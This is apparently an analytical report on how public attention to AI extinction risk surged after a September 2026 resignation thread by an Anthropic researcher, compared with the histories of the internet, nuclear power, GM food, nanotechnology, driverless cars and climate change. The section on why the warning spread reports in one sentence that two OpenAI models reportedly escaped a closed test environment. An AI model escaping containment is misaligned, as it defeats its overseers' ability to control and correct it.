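General news outlets began covering the story the next day. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) appeared at 5:23 p.m. Eastern on September 9. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an "online panic" among people who had just discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the risk of human extinction. Prominent politicians in both American parties and in Britain responded within about 48 hours of the thread. On September 12, Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout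 has begun* (2026) described worry about AI in offices and around dinner tables. By September 13, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and had published a plan for continuing to build AI.

The story was still in the news on September 28, when CNN published a feature by Shammas (2026), *Parents confront a new fear*. It opens with a mother of three who read the warnings while walking home from her children's school. She worked on AI's effects on jobs and knew the subject well, but said she reacted "as a mother".

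### How large the surge was and how quickly it faded

Views of Coxon's thread grew quickly at first, then slowed within five days. Axios reported more than 115 million views on September 9, Forlini (2026) in Fortune reported more than 150 million on the afternoon of September 10, and paddo counted 169 million on September 13. By these rough counts, the thread gained about 115 million views in its first day, 35 million in its second and 19 million over the next three (about 6 million a day).

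A daily count that drops from 115 million to 35 million is halving about every 14 hours. At that rate the total would have leveled off at

115 million / (1 − 35/115) = 165 million,

which is close to paddo's figure. The reports don't give exact times for their counts, so it would be safer to say that new views halved every half-day or so.

Attention to the subject lasted longer than attention to the thread, because people moved on from Coxon's posts to replies, articles and arguments about them. The CNN feature came out nearly three weeks later, when the thread was presumably gaining few new views. The feature shows that editors still thought the subject would interest readers, but one article can't show how fast attention was falling. Measuring that would take daily counts of articles or page views, starting before September 8 and continuing until they returned to their old baseline or settled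 at a new one.

The view counts also don't measure how many people saw the thread. Lichtenberg writes of "over 100 million accounts", but X counts each time a post appears on a screen, so one person can add several views. The users are also spread around the world. Comparisons between posts on X are more reliable, because X counts their views the same way. Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024, which said safety had taken second place to "shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post about leaving Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, which warned that the world was in peril, drew about 1 million in 48 hours. Coxon's thread drew about 150 times as many views as Sharma's post in roughly the same time.

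### Were Americans more worried than before?

Pollsters can show that opinion changed after an event like this only by asking the same question in the same words before and after it. In October 2025, eleven months before the thread, a Yahoo/YouGov poll found that a majority of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. If a majority said the same in September 2026, that would not be evidence that Coxon or Hubinger had changed anyone's mind.

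Measuring a change in public opinion requires repeating the same question rather than asking a similar one. People give a forecast when asked whether AI is *likely* to destroy humanity, but report a feeling when asked whether they are *concerned* that it might. Someone who put the risk at 10% would have to answer no to the first question but could truthfully answer yes to the second. If 55% said yes to the first question one year and 75% said yes to the second the next year, the wording could account for the whole difference.

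Pew Research Center and Emerson both asked about concern over AI in the summer of 2026. Repeating either question would measure the change since then, but not precisely. When about half of respondents are concerned, two polls of 1,000 people have to differ by nearly six points for the difference to be statistically significant, given the usual loss of precision from weighting. A surge that made 4% of Americans newly concerned could therefore go undetected.

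Repeated polls show that public opinion turned against data centers in early 2026, months before September. Lichtenberg reports that tracking by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all dated the change to February and March, when a public that had been split evenly three ways became mostly opposed. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centers rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. Gallup and The Economist/YouGov both found at least 71% opposed to a data center in their own area, which is more than oppose a nuclear plant. These answers are mostly about land and power bills, so counting them as part of the September surge in attention to AI would confuse two subjects and misdate the change in opinion by half a year.

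### Why Gallup's figure stayed at 1%

Only Gallup's "most important problem" question has published results with the same wording from both before and after the thread. The table below gives Gallup's monthly percentages for technology and three of the subjects it competes with.

| 2026 poll | Computers and technology | Economic problems | Government and poor leadership | War in the Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
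| April | 1% | 32% | 28% | 8% |
| May | Under 0.5% | 37% | 26% | 5% |
| June | Under 0.5% | 36% | 26% | 4% |
| July | Under 0.5% | 28% | 28% | 3% |
| August | 1% | 38% | 25% | 5% |
| September | 1% | 31% | 30% | 7% |

The October figure for computers and technology was also 1%. It is the best measure of the surge because Gallup began its September interviews on about September 1, a week before Coxon posted. If the September poll ran as long as the July poll, which took place from July 1 to 19 (Gallup, 2026), it included some people who had heard the warnings and others who were interviewed too early to have heard them.

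The reported share went from under 0.5% to 1% in August, a month before the event that might seem to explain the change. The difference may reflect only sampling error and rounding. If the true share were steady at 0.5%, each poll would be slightly more likely than not to round up to 1%, and three in a row would do so about one time in six. Gallup had also reported 1% in April and, according to its earlier table, in December 2025.

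Gallup's reading of 1% limits how large the effect can have been. After weighting, a Gallup poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 600. Such a poll would have shown 1% or less only about one time in a hundred if 3% of Americans saw technology as the country's main problem by October, and about one time in six if 2% did. The surge could therefore have doubled AI's share without the poll showing it, but it almost certainly didn't triple it.

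That seems a small effect for something so many people were reading about, mainly because the question records only what comes to mind first, or occasionally second. Someone who heard that an Anthropic scientist fears extinction could move AI from twentieth to fifth on her list of worries and still tell Gallup about prices. The people most likely to change their answers already ranked AI second, and there were few of them. Even if every voter who put AI second in Echelon's June poll had moved it to first, its share would have reached only 4%.

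Competition from other subjects is a less convincing explanation. Mentions of economic problems fell by seven points between August and September, which should have made it easier for other subjects to rise. Government and poor leadership rose by five points and the Middle East by two, but technology didn't rise at all. Some people who were angry that nobody was regulating AI may have complained about the government, and Gallup would then have counted their answers under government instead of technology. But the government figure was 32% in January, so anger about AI isn't needed to explain September's 30%.

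The question's wording also makes the poll less likely to pick up a warning like Hubinger's, because Gallup asks about the country today and Hubinger was talking about all of humanity over the next decade. Many people may have believed Hubinger and talked about him, but reasonably given Gallup a different answer.

### AI as a midterm issue

Polls about the November midterm elections also put AI well below the leading issues. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, only 6% named AI or data centers among the three issues they expected to matter most to voters, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. The share naming AI was similar among Democratic (7%) and Republican (5%) staff. Knowing voters is part of these staff members' job, but their answers are still guesses rather than measurements of what voters think.

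In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted their local congressional candidates to discuss, again without giving them a list. Economic issues led with 29%, followed by government ethics and reform with 9% and immigration with 7%. AI did not appear in Pew's table, where the lowest share was 4%. The same survey suggests one reason the subject was of little use to campaigns. On AI policy, 51% of adults agreed with neither party, so a candidate could not rely on her party's reputation to win votes on the issue.

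Both polls came before the surge. Seven weeks after it, Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported for Gallup that the economy, health care and the war with Iran were voters' leading priorities. The three polls asked different questions, so we can't tell from them whether AI moved up. AI was not near the top in any of them, either before the thread or in the last week of October.

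### Why did this warning spread?

Others had made Coxon's argument before. Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier resignations or mass statements over safety at leading AI companies since 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, resigned from OpenAI a year later, and Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. All of these people except Sharma were better known than Coxon or spoke as a large group.

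Hubinger's reply is one likely cause. Axios wrote that it made the warning "vastly more explosive". He still worked at Anthropic, led the team responsible for the problem, gave a probability, and admitted that there was no plan. The researchers and executives who signed the extinction statement of May 2023 gave no probability and admitted nothing about any company. Axios compared his reply to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

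But an alarming number from an insider had not drawn this much attention before. In 2025 Amodei, who runs the company, told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". His phrase was vaguer than "kill all humans", and he wasn't confirming a resignation that people were already reading about. The resignation thread and Hubinger's reply may have mattered more together than either did alone, but he replied so soon that the view counts can't show how far the thread would have spread without him.

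Lichtenberg emphasizes timing most. Hinton resigned when ChatGPT was five months old and data centers were not a political issue, so his warning had no existing anger to build on. Coxon posted after six months of majority opposition to data centers. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, according to the tracking group Data Center Watch. This opposition explains why 2026 was more favorable than 2023, but not why September was so different from July. The employees' letter in July had more than 1,100 signatures, followed an alarming incident and reached nearly the same public.

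Suspicion of Anthropic may also have helped to spread the story, since it gave people who thought the warning was a stunt, as well as those who thought it was sincere, a reason to post about it. The company was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or a way of advertising how powerful the company's products were. The Daily Wire called the affair "an op" but thought the concerns still deserved serious attention. Coxon answered that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation because he had left without any Anthropic shares.

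Chance must also have played a part. People share things because they see many others sharing them, so a small early advantage can decide which of several similar warnings spreads widely. Lichtenberg therefore points out that the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was more credible than Hinton or Sharma. With only one warning that spread enormously and several that spread much less, nobody can estimate how much each cause contributed.

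The earlier warnings also had effects, but different ones. More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Then, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), people began using AI for work, school and planning birthday parties, and stopped talking about the end of the world. The piece came out in March 2026, less than six months before the subject returned. But concern about AI, as measured by Pew, rose in 2023 and never went back down. People can stop talking about extinction and still be worried, so a drop in news coverage by November would not by itself show that the September warnings had no lasting effect.

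A forecaster could have anticipated much of this in August 2026. The polls on data centers and the employees' letter were already public. Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* summarized a July newspaper report on young people who were giving up careers to join protest groups and think tanks, amid a wider backlash over layoffs, data centers and hacking tools. Further warnings from insiders were also likely. There had been four in the 39 months from May 2023, or about 1.2 a year, and if they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more within a year is about 70%. Nobody could have predicted from the record that the next one would come from a little-known researcher on September 8, or that it would reach 150 times as many screens as Sharma's.

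### Was this a fire alarm for AI?

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event would ever serve as a "fire alarm" for advanced AI. The essay begins with an experiment published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. People in a group try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, and everyone else's calm persuades them that nothing is wrong.

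Yudkowsky pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is. People leave when it rings because they know everyone else has heard it too, so nobody will look foolish for standing up. He expected no equivalent for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. He thought there would be no breakthrough after which experts agreed that it was close, so people could never act on the danger without risking embarrassment.

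The events of September 2026 fit the first half of that prediction. Axios notes that AI's abilities had grown dramatically over the previous year, but the surge in attention began with a resignation, not with a technical result that experts accepted as the signal.

The second half looks weaker. Lichtenberg thinks that talk of extinction had moved inside the Overton window, the range of positions that a politician can safely hold at a given time. Hubinger, Marks and Benton said publicly, while employed by an AI company, that they thought the technology could kill everyone. This is like several people in the experiment saying aloud that they could smell smoke, which would break the silence that kept the students in their seats. Their statements didn't require a technical milestone that everyone accepted.

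The surge made it easier to say that AI might cause extinction, but an alarm is also supposed to make people act, and Yudkowsky's argument was about whether people would act as if they believed the warning. Amodei mostly agreed with it and published a plan to carry on. Many other people treated it as a question about Anthropic's motives, which gave them a reason not to act that the students in 1968 didn't have. Gallup's 1% also suggests that few Americans had begun to treat AI as the most urgent problem.

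His argument is also hard to refute because he allowed that the situation might change very near the end, so an alarm a few months before the first artificial general intelligence would arguably confirm it. A fair test needs a threshold and a date. For example, the argument would fail if, well before anyone had built such a system, most AI researchers said in a regular survey that they expected one within two years, and governments began acting on that answer.

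## How long did the internet and other technologies take to reach public attention?

The internet took between five months and 26 years to reach public attention, depending on the starting event and the measure of attention used. Researchers had been using it daily for a decade before American newspapers began covering it regularly in 1993. Some technologies took longer, some became famous before they worked, and some never reached the public.

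### The internet before 1993

The internet grew out of ARPANET, a network that the US Defense Department funded to connect computers at universities and research laboratories. Two sites in California exchanged the first message in October 1969. On January 1, 1983, ARPANET switched to TCP/IP, the set of rules that the internet still uses to pass data between separate networks.

In March 1989 the British computer scientist Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web, a system of linked pages that anyone on the internet could read. He opened it to outsiders in August 1991. In 1993 programmers at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois released Mosaic, a free browser that showed pictures alongside text and let people follow links with a mouse.

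The internet had made the front pages once before, in November 1988, when the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled thousands of computers. Cornish, in *The Framing of the Internet by the Traditional Mass Media*, examined more than 900 articles from 1988 to 1995 and found that the press portrayed the internet as a dangerous new technology throughout. But there were few such articles in the early years, and the worm didn't lead to steady coverage.

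### The news coverage of 1993

Steady coverage of the internet began in 1993, and people who worked on the internet found the attention hard to explain. In *Why Now?*, a column for the trade newspaper Network World, Bradner (1993) counted about 22 articles that mentioned the internet in major American publications over two and a half months of 1992. There were more than 170 in the same months of 1993.

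Bradner could see no logical reason why coverage had risen nearly eightfold in a year. The internet was growing by a little over 7% a month, so it had only slightly more than doubled over the same period (1.07¹² = 2.25). It had also been growing at about that rate for some time without much coverage. He considered two possible explanations: the Clinton administration's interest in data networks, and the number of users passing some threshold. But he mainly suggested that journalists copy one another, like penguins on an ice floe that all jump in once one has jumped and survived.

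The Mosaic web browser came slightly too late to cause the surge in press coverage of the internet in 1993. A list of that year's articles on the Interesting People mailing list (1993) includes a front-page New York Times story from March 4 about a radio program distributed over the internet. Mosaic reached version 1.0 in April, and ordinary Windows and Macintosh computers couldn't run it until the autumn. History of Information's *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet in 1993* reproduces a news report that NCSA's Web service was answering almost 100,000 requests a day in June and almost 400,000 in October. Most of the Web's early growth therefore came during or after the surge in coverage. Mosaic probably did more to sustain attention, because people who went online out of curiosity in 1994 found something they could use. ChatGPT, by contrast, had been used by a million people before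 most of the articles about it appeared.

Article counts from this period are useful for dating the rise in coverage but not for judging how much coverage there was. Treese's *20 more fascinating facts from the Internet Index* reports more than 2,300 newspaper and magazine articles for the first nine months of 1993, or about 256 a month, while Bradner's figure works out at 68 a month. Treese evidently counted many more publications, so a forecaster comparing Bradner's 1992 figure with Treese's 1993 figure would think that coverage had risen almost thirtyfold.

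Journalists also changed the words they used. In 1995, major newspapers used the phrase "information superhighway" in 4,562 stories, according to Nexis news database figures that jps passed on to a mailing list in *effects of commercialization*. By 1999 the number had fallen to 842, although far more people were online. An analyst tracking only that phrase would have concluded that interest in the internet had dropped by four fifths.

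### What Americans knew in 1995

By January 1995, a book on public access to the internet had described Time magazine's July 1994 cover story as the internet's entry into popular culture, according to the Elon/Pew Predictions Database. That February, a New York Times reporter compared the Web to the printing press and the telephone, and also called it "a prodigious productivity waster" (quoted in The 1995 Blog, 2015). But readers of technology columns knew much more about the internet than the average American.

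The best evidence on the general public comes from the Times Mirror Center, the polling organization that later became the Pew Research Center. Between May 25 and June 22, 1995, its interviewers asked 3,603 adults whether they had ever heard of the internet and, if so, what it was. Times Mirror Center's *Technology and On-Line Use 1995 Topline* (1995) gives the answers:

| Answer | Share of adults |
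|---|---|
| A computer network | 23% |
| The "information superhighway" | 11% |
| Something vague about computers | 21% |
| An incorrect answer | 3% |
| Not sure, or never heard of it | 42% |

In June 1995, 58% of adults had at least some idea what the internet was, but only 34% could describe it correctly, so whether most adults had noticed it by then depends on the threshold. In the same survey, 53% could name Newt Gingrich as Speaker of the House. The 42% who had no idea what the internet was included people who weren't sure whether they had heard of it, so Pew Research Center overstated the figure when it later wrote that 42% had never heard of it. Computerworld's *As Web's 25th anniversary approaches, 87% of U.S. is online* (2014) repeated the claim.

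Many people had opinions on regulating computer networks before they knew much about the internet. The same survey found that 52% favored a law against computer networks carrying pornographic or adult material, 41% opposed one, and only 7% had no opinion. The US Senate voted 84 to 16 for such a law on June 14, while the interviews were still under way.

Few people were online in 1995. Pew puts the share of adults with internet access that year at 14%. Los Angeles Times' *Technology* (1995) reported a Nielsen estimate that 11% of people in the United States and Canada had used the internet in the past three months. A survey for the publisher O'Reilly, described in Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1995), found 3.7% of American adults online. Critics thought Nielsen's first survey was inflated, according to Los Angeles Times' *The Net May Snare Us All*, and Nielsen refined its method before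 the next one.

Even fewer people had used the Web. Pew Research Center found that in 1995 only 21% of online users had tried it, or about 3% of all adults, since 14% of adults were online. Most Americans who had heard of the internet that year therefore hadn't used it themselves. By October 1996, 73% of online users had tried the Web.

Public attention to the internet had been building since 1993, but histories of the internet boom often start with August 9, 1995, when Netscape first sold shares to the public. Netscape, a browser company founded with several of Mosaic's programmers, priced the shares at $28, and they closed that day at $58.25. The offering may have drawn in investors and the financial press, but it came two years after Bradner's column and seven weeks after the Times Mirror interviews ended. The number of Americans subscribing to an online service had also more than doubled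 before the offering, from 5 million in the winter of 1994 to nearly 12 million in June 1995, according to Pew Research Center.

### How the starting date changes the lag

The table below shows the internet's lag from four capability dates to two salience dates. The first salience date is September 1993, when Bradner reported the surge in coverage. The second is June 1995, by which time most adults had at least a vague idea of what the internet was. They may have reached that point sooner, because no earlier poll included the same question.

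| Capability date | What people could first do | Lag to September 1993 | Lag to June 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1969 | Send data between distant computers on ARPANET | 24 years | 26 years |
| January 1983 | Send data between separate networks with TCP/IP | 11 years | 12 years |
| August 1991 | Read Web pages from anywhere on the internet | 2 years | 4 years |
| April 1993 | Browse the Web with Mosaic 1.0 | 5 months | 2 years |

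Each of these capability dates is defensible for a different purpose. An official estimating how long engineers could work on a communications network without public scrutiny would start from 1969 or 1983. A company estimating how soon the public notices a product that beginners can use would start from Mosaic. The lag for AI varies similarly, from 30 months measured from GPT-3 to a few weeks measured from ChatGPT.

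Choosing the starting date in hindsight can make any lag look short. Once a technology is famous, a forecaster can usually find an improvement that came just before the attention and call it the real beginning. In 1985, nobody could have known that the internet would need a browser to gain public attention. A forecaster therefore has to write down what the technology must be able to do before looking at when people noticed it.

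A well-known claim holds that radio took 37 or 38 years to reach 50 million listeners and television took 13 years to reach as many viewers, while the internet reached 50 million users in four. *The Internet as Hyperbole* points out that people who repeat the claim usually leave out the dates and places, and that nearly the same figures appear in one version about the United States and another about Asia. The four-year figure also depends on counting from the 1990s. Counting from the first ARPANET message, the internet took more than 25 years, which is much closer to the figure for radio.

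### Nuclear power, genetically modified food, nanotechnology and driverless cars

Nuclear power was an established industry in the United States before it became a major national controversy. The country's first full-scale civilian plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began supplying electricity in December 1957. By 1978 about 70 reactors were producing roughly an eighth of the country's electricity. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island, also in Pennsylvania, lost cooling water and partly melted. It released little radiation, but for several days officials couldn't say whether the accident would get worse, and about 140,000 people left the area. In polls by CBS News and the New York Times, approval of building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in July 1977 to 46% in April 1979. At least 65,000 people marched against nuclear power in Washington that May.

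The accident turned an existing dispute into a national one. Californians had voted on restricting nuclear plants in June 1976, and police had arrested more than 1,400 protesters at a construction site in Seabrook, New Hampshire, in May 1977. Existing organizations could gather enough people for a march within six weeks. The film *The China Syndrome*, about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days before the accident. If salience were measured by local protests, for example, nuclear power's salience date would be several years earlier.

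The time a technology takes to reach public attention can vary widely from place to place, as it did with genetically modified food. American shops began selling the first modified whole food, a slow-softening tomato, in May 1994. From 1996, British supermarkets sold clearly labeled purée made from another modified tomato, and customers bought it with little objection. Later that year, American soybeans arrived in Europe with modified and ordinary beans mixed, so shoppers could no longer choose whether to buy modified food. In August 1998 a scientist said on British television that modified potatoes had harmed rats, and by February 1999 the subject was on the front pages of national newspapers. The European Union approved no new modified crops between late 1998 and 2004.

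American farmers were meanwhile planting genetically modified soybeans on more than half of their soybean land, and few consumers noticed. In a 2006 poll for the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology, only 26% of Americans thought they had ever eaten modified food, although it was in most processed products. Labeling laws are one sign of attention that can be dated in both Europe and the United States. The European Union required labels for modified soy and maize in May 1998, and the United States passed a national labeling law in July 2016, after campaigns in several states.

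Trust in regulators may explain the difference. In March 1996, after years of telling people that beef was safe, the British government announced that "mad cow disease" had probably infected humans. The modified soybeans arrived a few months later. American regulators had no comparable failure. But labeling laws also depend on lobbying and on how legislatures work, so the gap in public attention was shorter than the 18 years between the two laws.

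Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, had most of the things people expect to attract public attention. In 1989, IBM researchers spelled the company's name with individual atoms. The US government began a national research program in 2001 and spent more than $10 billion on it in the first decade. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in Wired magazine in 2000 that self-copying machines could end human life. In 2004, Britain's Royal Society called for tighter control of loose nanoparticles.

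The public hardly noticed nanotechnology. Hart Research polled Americans about it each year for the Woodrow Wilson Center, a policy institute in Washington. The share who had heard nothing at all about it was 42% in 2006 and 2007, 49% in 2008 and 37% in 2009. In each of those years, no more than one in ten said they had heard a lot.

The 2006 figure happens to match the share of Americans who couldn't say anything about the internet in 1995. A forecaster with only those two polls might have expected nanotechnology to follow the internet's path. Repeated polls and usage figures would have shown the difference. Awareness of nanotechnology barely changed in three years, while online subscriptions had more than doubled in under 18 months. People could also go online themselves, whereas they encountered nanotechnology inside sunscreen and computer chips.

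Driverless cars became famous before the public could ride in them. Google revealed in October 2010 that it was testing cars that steered themselves. In July 2014, Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak of the University of Michigan found that 71% of the Americans they surveyed had heard of such vehicles. A Pew survey in May 2017 put the figure at 94%. Google's sister company Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. It reached 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024. Attention came early because anyone who has driven a car can picture one without a driver, and because companies had reasons to publicize their prototypes.

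The lag is negative only because the capability is defined here as carrying paying passengers. In October 2005, five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course in a race organized by the Defense Department's research agency. The lag from that race to the 2014 survey is about nine years.

| Technology | Capability date | Salience date | Measure of attention | Trigger | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
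| Internet | January 1983 (TCP/IP) | By June 1995 | Most US adults have some idea what it is | No single event | 12 years |
| Nuclear power, US | December 1957 (Shippingport) | May 1979 | A protest march of more than 50,000 people | Three Mile Island | 21 years |
| Modified food, European Union | May 1994 (first sale, in the US) | May 1998 | Labels required by law | Mixed soybean shipments | 4 years |
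| Modified food, US | May 1994 (first sale) | July 2016 | Labels required by law | State labeling campaigns | 22 years |
| Nanotechnology, US | 1989 (single atoms arranged) | None by 2009 | Half of adults have heard at least "some" about it | None | More than 19 years |
| Driverless cars, US | October 2020 (public rides) | By July 2014 | Most adults have heard of them | Google's announcement, then publicity | −6 years |

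The five completed lags average 11 years, but that average is not a reliable basis for forecasting. The measures differ from row to row because no pollster asked the same question about all these technologies. The average also leaves out nanotechnology, the only one that never gained public attention.

### The technologies that nobody remembers

A list of past technologies made from memory will mostly contain the ones that became famous. Suppose that 200 technologies reach their capability dates in some decade and that 20 of them, or 10%, become salient within 15 years. A historian might remember 18 of those 20 but only six of the 180 that stayed obscure. On her list, 18 of 24 technologies, or 75%, became salient. Careful research on each of the 24 wouldn't correct the error, because it comes from the technologies missing from the list.

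This problem affects both the table above and much larger studies. In *Quantitative analysis of culture using millions of digitized books*, Michel, Shen and colleagues (2011) tracked how often books mentioned 154 inventions. They grouped the inventions by date and measured how many years after invention each group's typical frequency of mentions passed 25% of its peak. This took more than 66 years for inventions from 1800 to 1840, 50 years for 1840 to 1880 and 27 years for 1880 to 1920.

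The study's method doesn't support the conclusion that attention now arrives within a few years. The inventions came from a Wikipedia list, whose editors tend to include what people still remember. Old inventions that became popular quickly and then disappeared may be missing, which would make the early lags look too long. The threshold is also a share of each invention's own peak, so nobody can tell that an invention has crossed it until the peak is over. Every invention eventually passes a quarter of its own peak, so even one that only specialists ever wrote about gets a lag. The study describes how mentions of remembered inventions grew, so it can't show how many inventions the public ignored.

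To estimate how often technologies reach public attention, a researcher needs a list compiled without knowing which ones would become famous. The researcher then checks every technology on the list against the same threshold, without dropping those that never crossed it. *Anatomy of Scientific Evolution* makes a related case for studying science and technology through large collections of digitized text, because conventional histories depend on what individual scholars happen to know.

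Old predictions are a convenient source of such lists. In January 2001 the magazine Technology Review named ten emerging technologies it expected to change the world. They included natural language processing, the field that later produced ChatGPT, and biometrics, which includes face recognition. They also included microphotonics, microfluidics and flexible transistors, which few people outside engineering could describe 25 years later. Someone writing the list from memory today would probably leave those three out. But magazine editors choose subjects they think will interest readers, so even this list probably has too many technologies that were likely to attract attention. Lists of government research programs or patent categories would have less of this bias but take much more work to check.

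### Does attention follow Gartner's hype cycle?

The hype cycle is the best-known attempt to describe how attention to a technology typically changes over time. Gartner, a research and advisory company, first published it in 1995 and updates it every year. It has five stages, which *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) lists as the technology trigger, the peak of inflated expectations, the trough of disillusionment, the slope of enlightenment and the plateau of productivity.

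*A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) describes the curve as the sum of a bell curve for early expectations, which rise and fall, and an S-curve for the technology's maturity, which grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The result is an early peak, a dip and a lasting plateau. If most technologies followed this path, a forecaster who saw a surge of attention could expect it to collapse and later partly recover.

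Gartner's charts record its analysts' judgments and don't measure attention. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) presents them as a scorecard for separating hype from reality and a guide to when companies should adopt a technology. Lee Rainie, who directed technology research at the Pew Research Center, said the hype cycle was "not specifically based on data", although he thought Gartner's placements often matched what other expert observers believed. Experts' expectations can also peak without the public noticing, as they did for nanotechnology.

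Researchers who looked for hype cycles have mostly failed to find them. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's technology databases for hype cycles and found inconsistencies in its reports. They still thought peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth studying, but suggested fitting them into other models of how technologies develop.

The investor Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's annual charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016). The 1995 chart included object-oriented programming, which became so common that people stopped talking about it. It also included "emergent computing", which disappeared, and speech recognition, which looked nearly ready but took decades more. According to *Worth Reading*'s summary (2020), he concluded, among other things, that many technologies die and that major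 ones went unnoticed even as they became mainstream.

The Economist's *Free exchange* extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data and found that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from innovation through excitement and disappointment to widespread use. Of those that fell into the trough of disillusionment, six in ten never recovered.

These two figures give a rough idea of what happened to the rest. If 40% of the technologies that entered the trough recovered, and those that recovered make up 20% of the total, then

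20% / 40% = 50%

of all the technologies entered the trough. About 30% of the total stayed there, and the other half never had a trough. This assumes that both figures describe the same set of technologies and that every technology that recovered also became widely used. On these numbers, a forecaster who sees a technology fall out of favor should think it more likely than not that it won't come back.

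One published claim to the contrary seems to be mistaken. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* cites a study of 151 technologies as showing that most pass through all five stages before they win widespread acceptance. The abstract of that study, *Picking the ICT technology winners* (Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen, 2020), describes six ways of ranking the technologies on Gartner's charts from 2008 to 2017, but gives no count of how many completed the cycle. The study's top ten includes quantum computing and autonomous vehicles, both far from widespread use in 2017.

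Of the cases in this section, driverless cars fit the hype cycle best. In 2016 Gartner placed them at the peak and estimated that mainstream use was more than ten years away, up from five to ten years in its estimate a year earlier, Analytics India Magazine reported. Enthusiasm then cooled, and the cars began carrying the public some years later. Nuclear power fits badly because its greatest surge of attention came after two decades of commercial use. American attention to genetically modified food also came long after adoption. Even where the shape fits, the curve has no fixed time scale, so almost any rise and fall can be matched to it afterwards.

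Gartner's charts have one advantage over lists made from memory, because its analysts chose the technologies before anyone knew how they would turn out. But they chose from technologies that people in the industry were already discussing, so a frequency taken from the charts applies only to those. They also missed some important ones, and Analytics India Magazine noted with surprise that the 2016 chart left out deep learning, the method behind ChatGPT.

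## What does climate change show about attention over decades?

Researchers have tracked attention to climate change since the 1980s, longer and in more detail than for almost any technology. Experts recognized the problem well before the public did. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C, but the subject didn't become front-page news until 1988. Since then, attention has risen and faded several times. In 2026 Americans' worry about climate change is near its record high, yet news coverage is roughly half what it was in 2021, and about 1% of Americans name the environment as the country's most important problem.

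### News coverage, worry and the most important problem

The main worldwide count of climate news comes from the Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO), a research group based at the University of Colorado Boulder. Its newspaper series starts in January 2004 and counts articles that contain "climate change" or "global warming". MeCCO's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025) ranks 2021 as the year with the most coverage, followed by 2022, 2023, 2019, 2007 and 2009. Coverage in 2025 was 38% lower than in 2021. In the first eight months of 2026, coverage was 25% lower than in the same months of 2025, according to MeCCO's *Windfall war profits* (2026). The two falls together put coverage at about half its 2021 level (0.62 × 0.75 = 0.47).

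Some of this decline could come from how MeCCO counts articles. It doesn't divide by the total number of articles that newspapers publish, and many newspapers have shrunk. Researchers also told Mooney (2025), in *The worrying question about climate journalism right now*, that journalists may write about "clean energy" or "net zero" without using either search term. But neither problem seems large enough to explain a halving. Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* reports climate stories as a share of all news, which corrects for shrinking newspapers. That share averaged 2.2% from January 2021 to November 2024 and 1.2% from then until March 2026. A member of the MeCCO team told Mooney that adding terms such as "climate crisis" changed the count for Spanish newspapers by only 11.9%.

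Since 1989, Gallup has asked Americans, usually in March, how much they worry about global warming. The table shows the share who answered "a great deal" at the main high and low points. The figures come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* and a year-by-year list by Climate Advocacy Lab (2026).

| 1989 | 1997 | 2000 | 2004 | 2007 | 2011 | 2017 | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 |
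|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 24% | 40% | 26% | 41% | 25% | 45% | 46% | 39% | 44% |

Small movements in this series mean little. Gallup got 28% in March 1999 and 34% in April. But the swings between about 25% and more than 40% are much too large to be sampling error.

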